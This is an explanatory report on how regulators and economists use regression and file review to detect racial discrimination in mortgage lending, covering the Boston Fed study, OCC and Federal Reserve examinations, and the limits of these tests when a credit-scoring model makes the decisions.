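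| Applicant | White, approved | Minority, approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, as above | 97.4% | 92.7% | 4.7 |
| Loan above 80% of the house's value | 92.8% | 81.5% | 11.4 |
| The same, plus a bankruptcy, foreclosure, judgment or collection | 81.8% | 60.4% | 21.4 |

The same coefficient produces all three gaps. Cutting the odds by two-thirds makes little difference to an applicant who is almost certain of approval, and much more to one who isn't. The logistic formula would produce the widening in this table from any negative race coefficient, so the widening is not evidence for the agencies' view that discrimination mostly affects marginal applicants. To test that view, the economists would have to let c differ between strong and weak files.

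The coefficient c can also reflect an omitted variable. If the lender objects to something that is more common among minority applicants, and examiners did not record it, c includes part of its effect. The Federal Reserve therefore followed every step-two regression with another file review. The program paired each denied application with approved ones that had the same or a lower predicted chance of approval, not counting race, and examiners searched the files for factors the equation had missed. In this examination, they attributed the result to such factors and found no evidence of illegal discrimination.

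### Reproducing each bank's policy

Banks have different lending policies, and an equation that suits one can misrepresent another. In 1999, the OCC economists Stengel and Glennon used three of their agency's examinations to argue for modeling each bank separately. Calem and Longhofer explain that the goal is to find out whether a bank applied its own policy to its applicants without regard to race, whatever that policy is.

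If a bank becomes much stricter once an applicant's debt payments reach 45 percent of income, the equation needs a variable for whether the applicant has reached that threshold. If debt enters the equation only as a smooth scale, the predictions will be wrong for applicants on either side of the threshold, and the race coefficient may pick up some of the error. The economists in the Federal Reserve's case study tried several versions and found that thresholds at 40 and 45 percent best described the bank's decisions.

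A regression that controls for a bank's lending policy can detect disparate treatment under the policy, but not the disparate impact of the policy itself. The $60,000 loan minimum, for example, would be one of the control variables, so if the lender applied it evenly, the race coefficient would be close to zero no matter how many minority applicants the minimum excluded.

The OCC considers regression when a bank has at least 50 approvals and 50 denials each for white applicants and one minority group, for one product at one office over 12 months. *The Effects of Choice-based Sampling and Small-sample Bias* (Dietrich, 2001) describes 16 such examinations since 1995. The banks had between 939 and 32,375 applications, from which the OCC drew samples of 212 to 716 files.

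Minority denials were often scarce, so the OCC sampled each combination of race and decision separately. This saves work but can distort the race coefficient. Here is an extreme, invented case:

| | Approved | Denied | Files drawn from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 2,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 50 | 50 |

The bank denied 9 percent of the white applicants and 20 percent of the Black applicants. In the sample, half of each group are denials, so the gap has vanished. An analyst can recover it from the sampling rates. White denials were 10 times as likely as white approvals to enter the sample, and Black denials were four times as likely as Black approvals. The correction to the race coefficient in a model of denial is therefore:

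log(10) − log(4) = log(2.5) ≈ 0.92

The odds of denial in the full data were indeed 2.5 times as high for Black applicants. The same correction works when the equation includes credit factors, but the OCC had not used it in any of the 16 examinations, according to Dietrich.

### Interest rates and fees

Examiners also check whether a lender charged similar borrowers different prices. In a file review, they focus on the terms loan officers could adjust, such as the rate, fees and points (upfront charges). They group loans from dates when the bank's pricing practices were the same, then look for borrowers in the comparison group who got better terms than protected-group borrowers with equal or stronger qualifications. The samples are smaller than for denials, with at most 75 loans from the protected group and 100 from the comparison group.

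For a regression, the outcome is the interest rate, r, and an ordinary linear equation will do:

r = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + c·M + u

The random error is u. A race coefficient of 0.25 means minority borrowers paid a quarter of a percentage point more than white borrowers with the same recorded factors. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, the difference between 6.5 and 6.75 percent is about $50 a month. The x's should be factors the bank legitimately uses to set prices, which may differ from those it uses to approve loans.

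If a bank attributes an average price gap to cost or risk, the agencies don't accept a general reference to "cost factors." Examiners ask the bank for specific differences between the comparison group borrowers with the lowest rates and the protected group borrowers with the highest. They then remove the loans the bank can account for and recalculate the averages. If the bank argues that some borrowers negotiated harder, examiners may contact customers to ask what rate the bank first quoted them.

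### When a model makes the decision

An examiner learns nothing from comparing identical files that a model has scored. Comparing files that differ cannot reveal an overlap either if the lender ranks applicants by score and always follows the cutoff, because every denied applicant will have a lower score than every approved applicant.

Lenders don't always follow the cutoff. In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and in a high-side override, it denies one who scored above it. Examiners include all the overrides for the product under review in their initial sample, and the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* has a procedure for comparing them across groups.

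The invented scorecard has a cutoff of 130 points. Suppose the bank still approved three white applicants with scores of 118, 122 and 127 because they had large savings. Examiners take the lowest of these scores, 118, and look for Black applicants who scored at least that high but were denied. If any of them also had large savings, the bank has to explain why it did not make the same exception for them.

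For high-side overrides, examiners start with the protected group. If the bank denied a Black applicant with 142 points because of a recent job change, examiners look for white applicants it approved with 142 points or fewer and check whether any had also just changed jobs. Both comparisons concern the reasons for overrides, so a bank could grant the two groups the same number of exceptions and still fail if it accepted a reason from white applicants that it rejected from Black applicants.

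Staff can also affect the score before the model produces it. In the overtime example, a model would receive a debt ratio of 42 percent for one applicant and 46 percent for the other, and might approve the first and deny the second. The model would have processed both files correctly, but an employee had created the difference between them. An examiner can find this by going back to the pay stubs. A regression on the recorded ratios would miss it by treating the difference as a legitimate credit factor.

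Staff can also treat applicants differently when verifying their information, such as by asking one for a missing bank statement but closing another's file as incomplete. In the Federal Reserve's case study, missing or unverifiable information was the main reason for 20 of the 43 denials. Calem and Longhofer thought statistics could help examiners notice a disparity in such denials, but only reading the files could show whether the bank had tried equally hard for both groups. Some lenders use an applicant's score to decide how much documentation to require, and examiners then check whether staff treated everyone in the same score range alike.

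Finally, an employee may decide which product, and so which model, an applicant gets. A loan officer could send one customer to the bank's standard mortgage and a similar customer to a more expensive subsidiary. Examiners ask who makes these referrals, what the written criteria are, and whether employees earn more for certain products. If employees have discretion, examiners identify the best-qualified protected group applicant who was sent to the worse product, then look for less qualified comparison group applicants who got the better one. The five agencies do not require proof that the customer lost money.

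All these checks depend on choices made by employees. A lender that allows no overrides, gathers its data automatically and assigns products by formula leaves examiners very few choices to compare. Any gap between groups at such a lender has to come from the applicants' data and the formulas.

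## How reliable was the regression test on human loan officers?

When a regression finds an effect of race, the cause may be unequal treatment or an omitted variable. Economists debated these two explanations throughout the 1990s, mostly as they applied to a single study of mortgage lending in Boston. Bank examiners could go further than the economists by searching the loan files for the omitted variable, but even that did not always resolve the question.

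### The Boston study

The HMDA data for 1990, the first to include each applicant's race, showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories, debts and down payments. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for the missing information, and *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) reported the results.

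They surveyed the 131 lenders in the area that had received at least 25 mortgage applications. They requested 38 additional facts about each Black or Hispanic applicant and each of 3,300 randomly selected white applicants, covering the applicant's finances, credit record and job, as well as the loan and the property. They chose these facts after talking to lenders and underwriters. The final sample had 3,062 applications. Lenders had denied 28.1 percent of the 722 Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3 percent of the 2,340 white applicants.

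In a logistic regression for denial, the race coefficient was 0.68, so a minority applicant's odds of denial were roughly twice (e^0.68 ≈ 1.97) those of a white applicant with the same recorded facts. Doubling the odds less than doubles the chance of denial, and the gap widens as the starting chance rises. A 2 percent chance becomes 3.9 percent, but a 50 percent chance becomes only 67 percent. Munnell and colleagues put the average increase in the chance of denial at about 60 percent, or a denial rate of 17 percent instead of 11 percent for applicants with the characteristics of the white group.

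They checked this by fitting an equation to the white applicants alone and applying it to the minority applicants' files. The equation predicted that lenders would have denied 20.2 percent of the minority applicants if they had treated them like white applicants. The recorded facts therefore explained 9.9 points of the 17.8-point gap in denial rates and left 7.9 points unexplained.

Minority applicants with flawless files had a 97 percent chance of approval. But more than 80 percent of all applicants had some flaw in their files, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws when the applicant was white. Munnell and colleagues doubted that examiners could detect this by reading files, because almost every denied applicant has a flaw that could justify the decision. Denied minority applicants also had weaker files, on average, than denied white applicants. The researchers found the pattern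 only by analyzing many applications together.

*The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending* (Bostic 1996) reexamined the data and found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants, which fits the regulators' belief that discrimination is most likely in close cases. It also found that minority applicants fared worse than white applicants under requirements for debt relative to income, but better under requirements for loan size relative to the house's value. A single race coefficient averages over such differences.

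### Were the data wrong or incomplete?

The study influenced regulators and attracted many critics. Two of its authors, Browne and Tootell, answered the critics in 1995 by rerunning the regression with many of the changes they had proposed. The starting equation, chosen to be comparable with the critics' work, had a race coefficient of 0.62. The odds in the last column are calculated from the coefficients.

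| Change | Race coefficient | Minority applicants' odds of denial, relative to white applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.86 |
| Remove extreme values | 0.62 | 1.86 |
| Use Horne's corrections to the data | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Add whether the file had unverifiable information | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| Add whether the credit history met the lender's guidelines | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Remove two lenders that Horne considered influential | 0.44 | 1.55 |

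All six coefficients are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

The economist Stan Liebowitz argued that the data were full of errors, pointing to approved applicants with negative net worth and large loans without mortgage insurance. David Horne, using notes from FDIC examiners who had checked about 100 of the denied applications, reported serious errors in 57 percent of the files. According to Browne and Tootell, many of these were disagreements over classification. If an applicant turned down a lender's counteroffer, for example, federal rules counted the application as denied, but Horne thought it should count as approved.

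Random errors in the credit factors can bias the race coefficient, although Browne and Tootell also argued that they normally would not. Such errors make a credit factor look less important than it is, and if minority applicants tend to do worse on that factor, the race coefficient includes part of that factor's effect. Horne's corrections are better evidence for Browne and Tootell's position, because they lowered the coefficient only slightly.

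The dispute over omitted variables centered on a survey question that asked lenders whether the applicant's credit history met their guidelines. The study had left the answers out of its regressions, and Liebowitz and Horne wanted to include them. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders answered after they knew whether they had approved the loan. Lenders said that some denied applicants with almost no recorded credit problems had failed the guidelines, and the answers depended on things unrelated to credit history, such as the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

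Either including or omitting this variable could bias the estimated effect of race. Lenders may have had good reasons for their answers that the survey's credit codes missed, in which case omitting the variable exaggerates the effect. But if lenders judged the same credit history more harshly when the applicant was Black, including it hides discrimination that the regression is supposed to detect. The regression can't show which of these happened.

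Anthony Yezer and coauthors argued that the size of the loan can depend on the likely decision as well as affect it, because an applicant who expects a denial may offer a larger down payment. If white applicants have more money to do this, the race coefficient could be too high. Browne and Tootell replied that few home buyers had much cash to spare. They also set the effect of loan size far above or below its estimated value, and the race coefficient stayed between 0.62 and 0.70.

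The finding depended on a small number of applications. Lenders had denied only about 200 minority applicants in the sample. Removing about 20 applications, mostly denials of minority applicants, would make the race coefficient statistically insignificant. Browne and Tootell pointed out that these applicants had strong files and were the most likely victims of discrimination. Removing them while keeping denied white applicants with equally strong files would distort the comparison. That is a good reason to keep them, but the result still depends on whether their files contained some problem missing from the data. The Boston researchers could not check this because they had no access to the files.

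### Combining 131 lenders

The Boston study fitted one equation to lenders with different policies, which can create a racial gap even when each lender treats Black and white applicants alike. In an invented example, Bank A denies 40 percent of applicants with a recent late payment and Bank B denies 10 percent, regardless of race, but more of the Black applicants go to Bank A.

| Applicants with a late payment | At Bank A | At Bank B | Denied by A | Denied by B | Overall denial rate |
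|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black applicants | 80 | 20 | 32 | 2 | 34% |
| 100 white applicants | 20 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 16% |

Munnell and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving each lender its own constant in the equation, and the race coefficient remained significant. But a constant makes a lender stricter or more lenient toward everyone by the same amount. If Bank A and Bank B differ only in how they treat late payments, a constant cannot fully capture the difference. The equation would need a separate weight on late payments for each bank.

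Stengel and Glennon avoided this problem by fitting a separate equation to each bank. In *Under-specified Models and Detection of Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, Dietrich (2003) summarizes the critics' work on omitted information, including Stengel and Glennon's, and notes that the effect of race shrank or disappeared when the critics added the missing information.

Horne argued that two lenders with many minority customers accounted for the Boston result. Browne and Tootell found that these two lenders received about half of the minority applications in the smaller sample Horne used. Removing them from the full sample lowered the race coefficient to 0.44 but did not eliminate it. Ross and Yinger later reanalyzed the Boston data and reviewed the criticisms in *The Color of Credit*. They concluded that the gaps reflected discrimination, and that differences in lending standards with a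 legitimate business purpose could not explain them.

The Boston result survived most of the proposed corrections, and the claim that its data contained errors was the weakest of the major criticisms. The study is good evidence that race affected mortgage decisions in Boston in 1990, though the size of the effect is less certain. It could not show which lenders were responsible. To find that out, regulators ran regressions on one bank at a time and then read the loan files.

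### A significant result that examiners dismissed

The Federal Reserve examination described by Calem and Longhofer shows how much the files could change the conclusion. The lender had denied 30 of 154 minority applicants and 13 of 186 white applicants. In the regression, a typical minority applicant was 2.8 times as likely to be denied as a similar white applicant, a statistically significant difference.

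Examiners then reviewed all 43 denials. Calem and Longhofer published a short summary of each one, and the table groups them by the main problem listed.

| Main problem listed | Minority applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unverifiable information | 14 | 6 |
| Unpaid debt in collection | 5 | 1 |
| Problem with the property | 2 | 1 |
| Another factor missing from the equation | 3 | 2 |
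| Only factors already in the equation | 6 | 3 |

The equation counted any debt in collection as a credit problem, but examiners had not recorded whether the applicant had since paid it. When they went back to the files, they found no case in which the bank had treated comparable white and minority applicants with unpaid collections differently. Other problems were too rare to include in a regression. For example, the bank turned down two applicants, one white and one minority, who wanted to buy condominiums in buildings with high vacancy rates.

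Missing information was a more worrying explanation, because the bank's staff might have tried harder to complete white applicants' files. Calem and Longhofer compared only these 20 denials with the approvals in another regression, and race was again significant. It also remained significant for the other denials when they looked only at people who had applied directly to the bank.

Most of the incomplete files came from mortgage brokers. Calem and Longhofer suggest that brokers sent the bank only applicants who appeared to qualify and left it to verify the details, so when the bank denied a brokered loan, the usual reason was missing or unverifiable information. Examiners found no sign that the bank had spent less time on the minority files it denied for this reason than on the white ones. They concluded that there was no evidence of illegal discrimination.

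Comparing the denied files would not reveal extra help that led to an approval. If an employee phoned a white applicant for a missing bank statement and the bank then approved the loan, the file would be among the approvals. To find such help, examiners would have to look for approved applications that had once been incomplete, and for notes showing how staff had completed them.

The published summaries also leave some denials hard to explain. One minority applicant had a 97 percent predicted chance of approval, and the only problem listed is a poor credit history, which the equation already included. Nine summaries list nothing beyond factors in the equation, although Calem and Longhofer say only two files contained no further information. The examiners may have had good explanations for the other seven, but a reader can't check them.

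### A disputed result that the OCC upheld

The OCC's *Appeal of Potential Violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1999) describes a case in which examiners compared Black and white applicants' files at a large bank and could not reach a conclusion. The bank used credit scores to decide on home improvement loans, but its underwriters did not strictly follow the scores or the written guidelines. The examiners were still troubled by inconsistencies in the decisions, so the agency ran a regression.

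The OCC reported that Black applicants were "approximately four times more likely to be denied" than similar white applicants, but it did not say whether this meant four times the rate or four times the odds. If the bank denied 20 percent of white applicants, four times the rate would mean denying 80 percent of similar Black applicants, while four times the odds would mean denying 50 percent. Dietrich's 2001 study of the OCC's sampling methods notes that the agency used logistic regression in all its statistical examinations, so the figure may well refer to odds.

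The bank hired a consultant, whose own regression found no discrimination. The bank also complained that the OCC had left out two important underwriting factors, had sampled too many denied minority applicants, and had not identified any similarly unqualified white applicants who got loans. It said that removing a single minority application made the OCC's result insignificant at the usual 5 percent level.

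The last complaint is weaker than it sounds. If a result is only just significant, removing one application can make it insignificant while barely changing the estimated effect of race. The missing underwriting factors could matter more, depending on how the bank used them and whether they differed by race.

The OCC's ombudsman considered the objections and upheld the finding, and the case went back to the supervisory office for referral to the Justice Department. A referral requires a "reason to believe," which is a much lower standard than proof. The Federal Reserve's examiners had found specific facts in the files to explain their regression result. At this bank, the file review neither confirmed the result nor explained it away, and the OCC relied on the regression.

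### Omitted variables can hide discrimination

Lenders often argued that omitted variables make discrimination look worse than it is. Minority applicants have weaker credit on average, so adding another credit factor should shrink the race coefficient. If this were always true, examiners could run a regression with only a few factors and safely stop if the race coefficient was not statistically significant.

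Dietrich tested this idea with 18 OCC examinations, which produced 31 estimates of the effect of race. Each examination had a full equation designed to reproduce the bank's own policy. Dietrich kept the basic variables, such as credit score, debt relative to income and loan size relative to the house's value, and removed the other 2 to 14 variables from each equation.

| Variables removed | Race estimate rose | Race estimate fell |
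|---|---|---|
| All the additional variables together | 23 of 31 (74.2%) | 8 of 31 (25.8%) |
| One at a time | 105 of 189 (55.6%) | 84 of 189 (44.4%) |

A higher estimate means the bank appeared more likely to deny minority applicants. The simpler equation usually overstated the effect of race, as lenders had claimed, but in about a quarter of the cases it understated the effect. Knowing which variable was missing did not help much in predicting the direction of the error. Leaving out the number of late mortgage payments, for example, raised 53 percent of the race estimates and lowered the rest. Dietrich treated the full equations as correct, though they could also have omitted relevant variables.

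Part of the difficulty comes from logistic regression. In an ordinary linear regression with race and one omitted factor, the error in the race coefficient is easy to calculate:

error = (effect of the omitted factor) × (difference in how common it is between the groups)

Suppose a credit problem adds 0.2 percentage points to the interest rate, and 30 percent of Black borrowers and 10 percent of white borrowers have it. Leaving it out of the regression adds 0.04 points to the race coefficient, which is the 0.2 points multiplied by the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups. If the problem is equally common in both groups, leaving it out causes no error in the race coefficient.

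In a logistic regression, omitting a factor can distort the race coefficient even when the factor is equally common in both groups. For example, a lender might give Black applicants three times the odds of denial that it gives white applicants with the same file. If it denies 10 percent of white applicants without a particular credit problem, it denies 25 percent of Black applicants without it (odds of 1/9 and 1/3). If it denies 50 percent of white applicants with the problem, it denies 75 percent of Black applicants with it (odds of 1 and 3).

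Now suppose the examiner has no record of the problem and can compare only the overall denial rates. Half the white applicants in every row below have the problem.

| Black applicants with the problem | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Apparent ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 2.33 |
| 60% | 30% | 55% | 2.85 |
| 70% | 30% | 60% | 3.50 |

In the first row, the problem is equally common in both groups, but leaving it out lowers the apparent ratio from 3 to 2.33 because mixing applicants with very different chances of denial pulls the ratio toward 1. In the second row, the problem is more common among Black applicants, which pushes the ratio up, but not enough to offset the mixing. The omission exaggerates discrimination, as lenders would expect, only in the third row.

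Mixing cannot create an effect of race where none exists. If the lender treated both groups alike and the problem were equally common in both, the apparent ratio would be 1. In this example, the test could falsely find discrimination only if the problem were more common among Black applicants. But real equations have many variables, which may be related to each other as well as to race, so an examiner can't easily work out which way an omission will change the result.

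### Choosing which files to read

The regressions also helped examiners find unusual decisions, such as the denial of an applicant with a high predicted chance of approval. Across the 18 examinations, the full equations flagged 1,281 applications for review. Dietrich's simpler equations missed 254 of these, or about 20 percent, and flagged 773 others. Even a crude regression could find most of the questionable files, but examiners would have to read more files.

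In seven of the examinations, the OCC used its review of those files to correct the data or remove applications with unusual circumstances. Eight of the ten race estimates fell as a result, and two rose. The regression was therefore most useful as a screen, with examiners reading the files before deciding what a racial gap meant. It was weaker as proof of discrimination, because the estimate could change substantially with the choice of variables or with facts found only in the files.

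File review was a better safeguard against false alarms than against missed discrimination. When a regression showed no significant effect of race, the OCC usually spent less effort on the files. But it sometimes got that result by mistake, because it had not corrected for its sampling methods. Dietrich's 2001 study applied the correction to 29 tests for an effect of race, from 16 examinations, and the conclusion changed in six. Five results changed from insignificant to significant, and one was no longer significant. The banks in those five tests had probably received a less thorough file review than they should have.

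## What does a regression on race show when a model makes the decision?

Suppose a lender decides every application by applying a cutoff to its underwriting model's score. An examiner could gather the decisions, record some credit factors and estimate a race coefficient, as the Federal Reserve and the OCC did with loan officers' decisions. But the coefficient would depend almost entirely on which of the model's inputs the examiner included in the regression.

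### Why a complete set of controls gives zero

Call the model's inputs x and its score F(x). The lender approves anyone whose score reaches the cutoff, and x does not include race. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A race coefficient compares applicants of different races who have the same values for all the control variables.
2. If the controls include every input, these applicants have the same x.
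3. Applicants with the same x have the same score, so the lender makes the same decision about them.
4. Race has nothing left to predict, and its coefficient is zero.

None of these steps depends on what the formula does. Suppose the lender adds a line to the invented scorecard that subtracts 40 points from anyone who lives in any of 50 ZIP codes where nearly all residents are Black. Approvals of Black applicants would fall sharply. An examiner who controlled for the four original inputs and the list of ZIP codes would still get a race coefficient of zero, because the few white residents lose the same 40 points. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, make the same point about redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods. A regression that controlled for neighborhood would find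 no discrimination, even though lenders were using neighborhood to discriminate.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to machine-learned models in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*. They rightly call the zero coefficient on race correct, since the model gave race no direct effect. But the examiner could have learned that from the model's list of inputs, which lenders already review. A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red groups and keep the red ones out of their models.

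### Why the logistic regression breaks down

An examiner who tries to confirm the zero with a logistic regression may get no usable estimate at all. Every score on the invented scorecard is a multiple of five, so the highest score the lender denies is 125 and the lowest it approves is 130. Suppose the examiner controls for the score, s:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b(s − 127.5) + c·M

The fitting procedure searches for the values of b and c that make the lender's actual decisions most likely. Here are the predictions for various values of b when c is zero.

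| b | Predicted chance of approval at 130 points | Predicted chance of approval at 125 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The lender approved everyone with 130 points and nobody with 125, so increasing b always improves the fit and b has no best value, which statisticians call separation. The race coefficient, c, also becomes meaningless, because once b is large enough, the score alone determines every prediction and the equation fits about equally well whether c is 0, −1 or 3.

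Software often reports a coefficient even when the data can't determine one. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone in the survey who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited it. The software reported a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, a standard error of 602.9 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value would conclude that paying the fee was unrelated to visiting, even though it predicted a visit perfectly. An examiner who saw such a p-value for the race variable might likewise report that the lender had passed, even though the regression had not estimated the effect of race.

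Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, review the usual remedies, and none of them suits a lender that always follows its cutoff:

- *Dropping a variable.* The regression will run if the examiner removes the score, but then it omits the one thing that determined the decisions.
- *Penalizing large coefficients.* This produces finite estimates, but it can also create an effect of race. Suppose most of the Black applicants near the cutoff have 125 points and most of the white ones have 130. The penalty keeps b too small to explain the decisions fully, and c turns negative to make up part of the difference.
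- *Setting aside the applicants whom the equation predicts perfectly.* Correia and colleagues prefer this approach, which works well when separation affects only some of the data. Here it affects every applicant, so none would remain.

A larger sample, the remedy that *Bring More Data!* examines, would not help either. More data can remove separation that arose by chance in a small sample, but this lender never makes an exception to its rule, so the separation would remain.

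The examiner can avoid the problem by using the score, rather than the decision, as the outcome. A linear regression of the invented scorecard's scores on its 12 input bands and race would recover the points table exactly, with a race coefficient of zero. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression of this general kind to relate VantageScore, a widely used credit score, to credit attributes and the racial makeup of ZIP codes for about 500,000 people in North Carolina. If a score does not use location, racial makeup can have a nonzero coefficient in such a regression only because the regression omits some of the score's inputs or enters them in the wrong form.

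### How missing controls create a gap

Leaving out an input can produce what looks like strong evidence of disparate treatment. Suppose a model denies applicants who have both debt payments above 43 percent of income and less than two months of savings. The table shows 1,000 invented applicants from each group.

| Applicants | Black | White | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 43% or less | 600 | 600 | Approve |
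| Debt above 43%, at least two months of savings | 160 | 280 | Approve |
| Debt above 43%, under two months of savings | 240 | 120 | Deny |

In both groups, 40 percent of applicants have high debt. But 60 percent of the high-debt Black applicants have low savings, compared with 30 percent of the high-debt white applicants. An examiner who recorded debt but not savings would find that the lender denied 60 percent of high-debt Black applicants and 30 percent of high-debt white applicants. The gap is 30 percentage points, and the Black applicants' odds of denial are 3.5 times as high. This model has no access to race, yet the effect is larger than the one the Federal Reserve found in its case study of a lender with human underwriters.

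If the examiner also records savings, the gap among high-debt applicants disappears, because in both groups the model approved everyone who had the savings and denied everyone who didn't.

The form of the equation also matters. Suppose 10 percent of the low-debt applicants in each group have low savings, and the examiner fits a linear regression for denial to all 2,000 applicants.

| Controls | Increase in the chance of denial attributed to being Black |
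|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Debt | 12 points |
| Debt and savings, entered separately | 4.3 points |
| Debt, savings and their interaction (having both problems) | 0 points |

Controlling for debt changes nothing because high debt is equally common in both groups. When debt and savings are entered separately, the equation gives low savings the same effect on everyone's chance of denial, an estimated increase of 64 percentage points. The true increase is 100 points for applicants with high debt and zero for everyone else. Black applicants are more likely to have both high debt and low savings, so the equation attributes to race part of the effect it underestimates for them.

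In this example the examiner needs to include only one interaction, but a model with 200 inputs has 19,900 possible pairs, and boosted trees can combine more than two inputs. Coots and colleagues note that online lenders' models often use thousands of proprietary variables, which makes omissions more likely. Even in the OCC's examinations of human decisions, which involved far fewer variables, Dietrich found that omissions could make the race estimate too high or too low. An examiner can avoid these omissions by controlling for the model's score, but then the race coefficient will always be zero for a lender that follows its cutoff.

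Neither the 30-point gap nor the zero shows whether the savings rule is justified. Low savings might triple the default rate among high-debt borrowers or not affect it at all. The regressions would look the same either way, because they use no repayment data.

### Choosing what to control for

A regression can make a race-blind rule look like disparate treatment if it has too few controls, and it can hide the rule's disparate impact if it has too many. Controlling for the $60,000 loan minimum, for example, would hide that rule's impact. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this second error included-variable bias. In an argument that Jung and colleagues quote, he points out that controlling for diplomas in *Griggs* would probably have reduced the estimated effect of race but would not have helped the employer's case, because the diploma requirement was the practice in dispute.

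A test of whether the lender applied its savings rule more strictly to Black applicants should therefore control for savings, but a test of whether the rule itself excludes them without a good reason should not.

Ayres suggested a compromise: keep the disputed variable, but limit its weight to what the lender can justify. Jung and colleagues turn this idea into a method they call risk-adjusted regression. For a lender it would work as follows:

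1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each applicant's risk of default, μ.
2. Run a regression of the lender's decisions on race and μ, with no other controls:

   log(p / (1 − p)) = g(μ) + c·M

Here g is a flexible curve that lets approvals rise or fall with risk in any pattern. The third step is to calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the results to change the conclusion.

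In the savings example, suppose high-debt borrowers default 8 percent of the time whether or not they have savings. All high-debt applicants then carry the same risk, and the 30-point gap remains after the adjustment for risk. If those with low savings default 20 percent of the time instead, the difference in risk explains the denials and the gap disappears. Unlike an ordinary regression, this one produces different results for a justified rule and an unjustified one.

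Jung and colleagues demonstrated the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York City rather than on loans. After they adjusted for the chance that a person was carrying a weapon, the racial gaps in searches were substantially larger than in a standard regression with every available control. The method is harder to apply to lending, because a lender that has always denied applicants with high debt and low savings has no record of how such borrowers repay. The risk estimates for those applicants, whose denials are in dispute, have to come from other lenders' data or from guesswork.

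### Mortgage prices at online lenders

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) chose the controls in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* according to what they thought the law would excuse. They studied interest rates on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy loans from lenders. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take on the risk of default in return for fees that depend mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A lender therefore has little reason to charge two borrowers in the same cell of the fee schedule different rates for credit risk.

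Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with large minority populations. Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at more than $450 million a year. The gaps at online (fintech) lenders were similar to those at other lenders for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller than at other lenders for FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

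The zero-coefficient argument does not rule out these gaps, because factors unrelated to credit risk were deliberately left out of the regressions. A race-blind pricing formula could charge more to customers who rarely compare offers, or in places with little competition, and both factors might be associated with race. Adding them to the regressions would shrink the gap without showing that they are acceptable reasons to charge more. Coots and colleagues, who include Bartlett, read the court decisions as accepting only creditworthiness as a justification and rejecting "market forces." The five bank agencies' older guidance allowed more justifications, so an economist who follows it would also need to control for a lender's costs.

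Bartlett and colleagues also studied denials and found gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points. These gaps are much weaker evidence because, as *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* points out, the estimates did not control for credit scores and other important underwriting factors.

### Separating lenders' decisions from automated recommendations

Most US mortgage applications go through an automated underwriting system before a lender's underwriter makes the final decision. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, *Journal of Finance*, 2025) studies the two stages separately, using nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The applications come from a confidential version of the HMDA data that includes credit scores, debt ratios and the systems' recommendations. The systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA, cannot use race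 or neighborhood.

Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The table shows how the gaps in denial rates changed as the economists added controls.

| Controls | Black–white gap (points) | Hispanic–white gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan size, income, lender and other recorded facts | 2 | 1 |

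They then replaced the lender's decision with the system's recommendation and kept the same controls. Black applicants were still 1.5 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get a favorable recommendation. The systems do not use race, so a regression with all of their inputs, correctly entered, would show no gap. The 1.5 points therefore measure the error from incomplete controls. For example, the systems consider the applicant's cash reserves, which are missing from the HMDA data. Economists can use this test to check their controls.

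The 1.5 points can't simply be subtracted from the 2-point gap in lenders' decisions, because that gap already takes the recommendation into account. The missing factors affect that gap only if lenders were stricter about them than the automated systems were. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the unexplained gap in recommendations was close to zero, but lenders' decisions still showed gaps of 1 and 1.4 points.

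Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo tested whether stricter standards could explain the remaining gaps by measuring how often each of the 100 largest lenders denied white applicants with similar recorded facts. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants, with correlations of 0.63 for Black, 0.50 for Hispanic and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The gaps at the most lenient lenders were close to zero. In a set of 48 lenders, the stricter ones also had fewer seriously late loans, even among borrowers with similar recorded risk.

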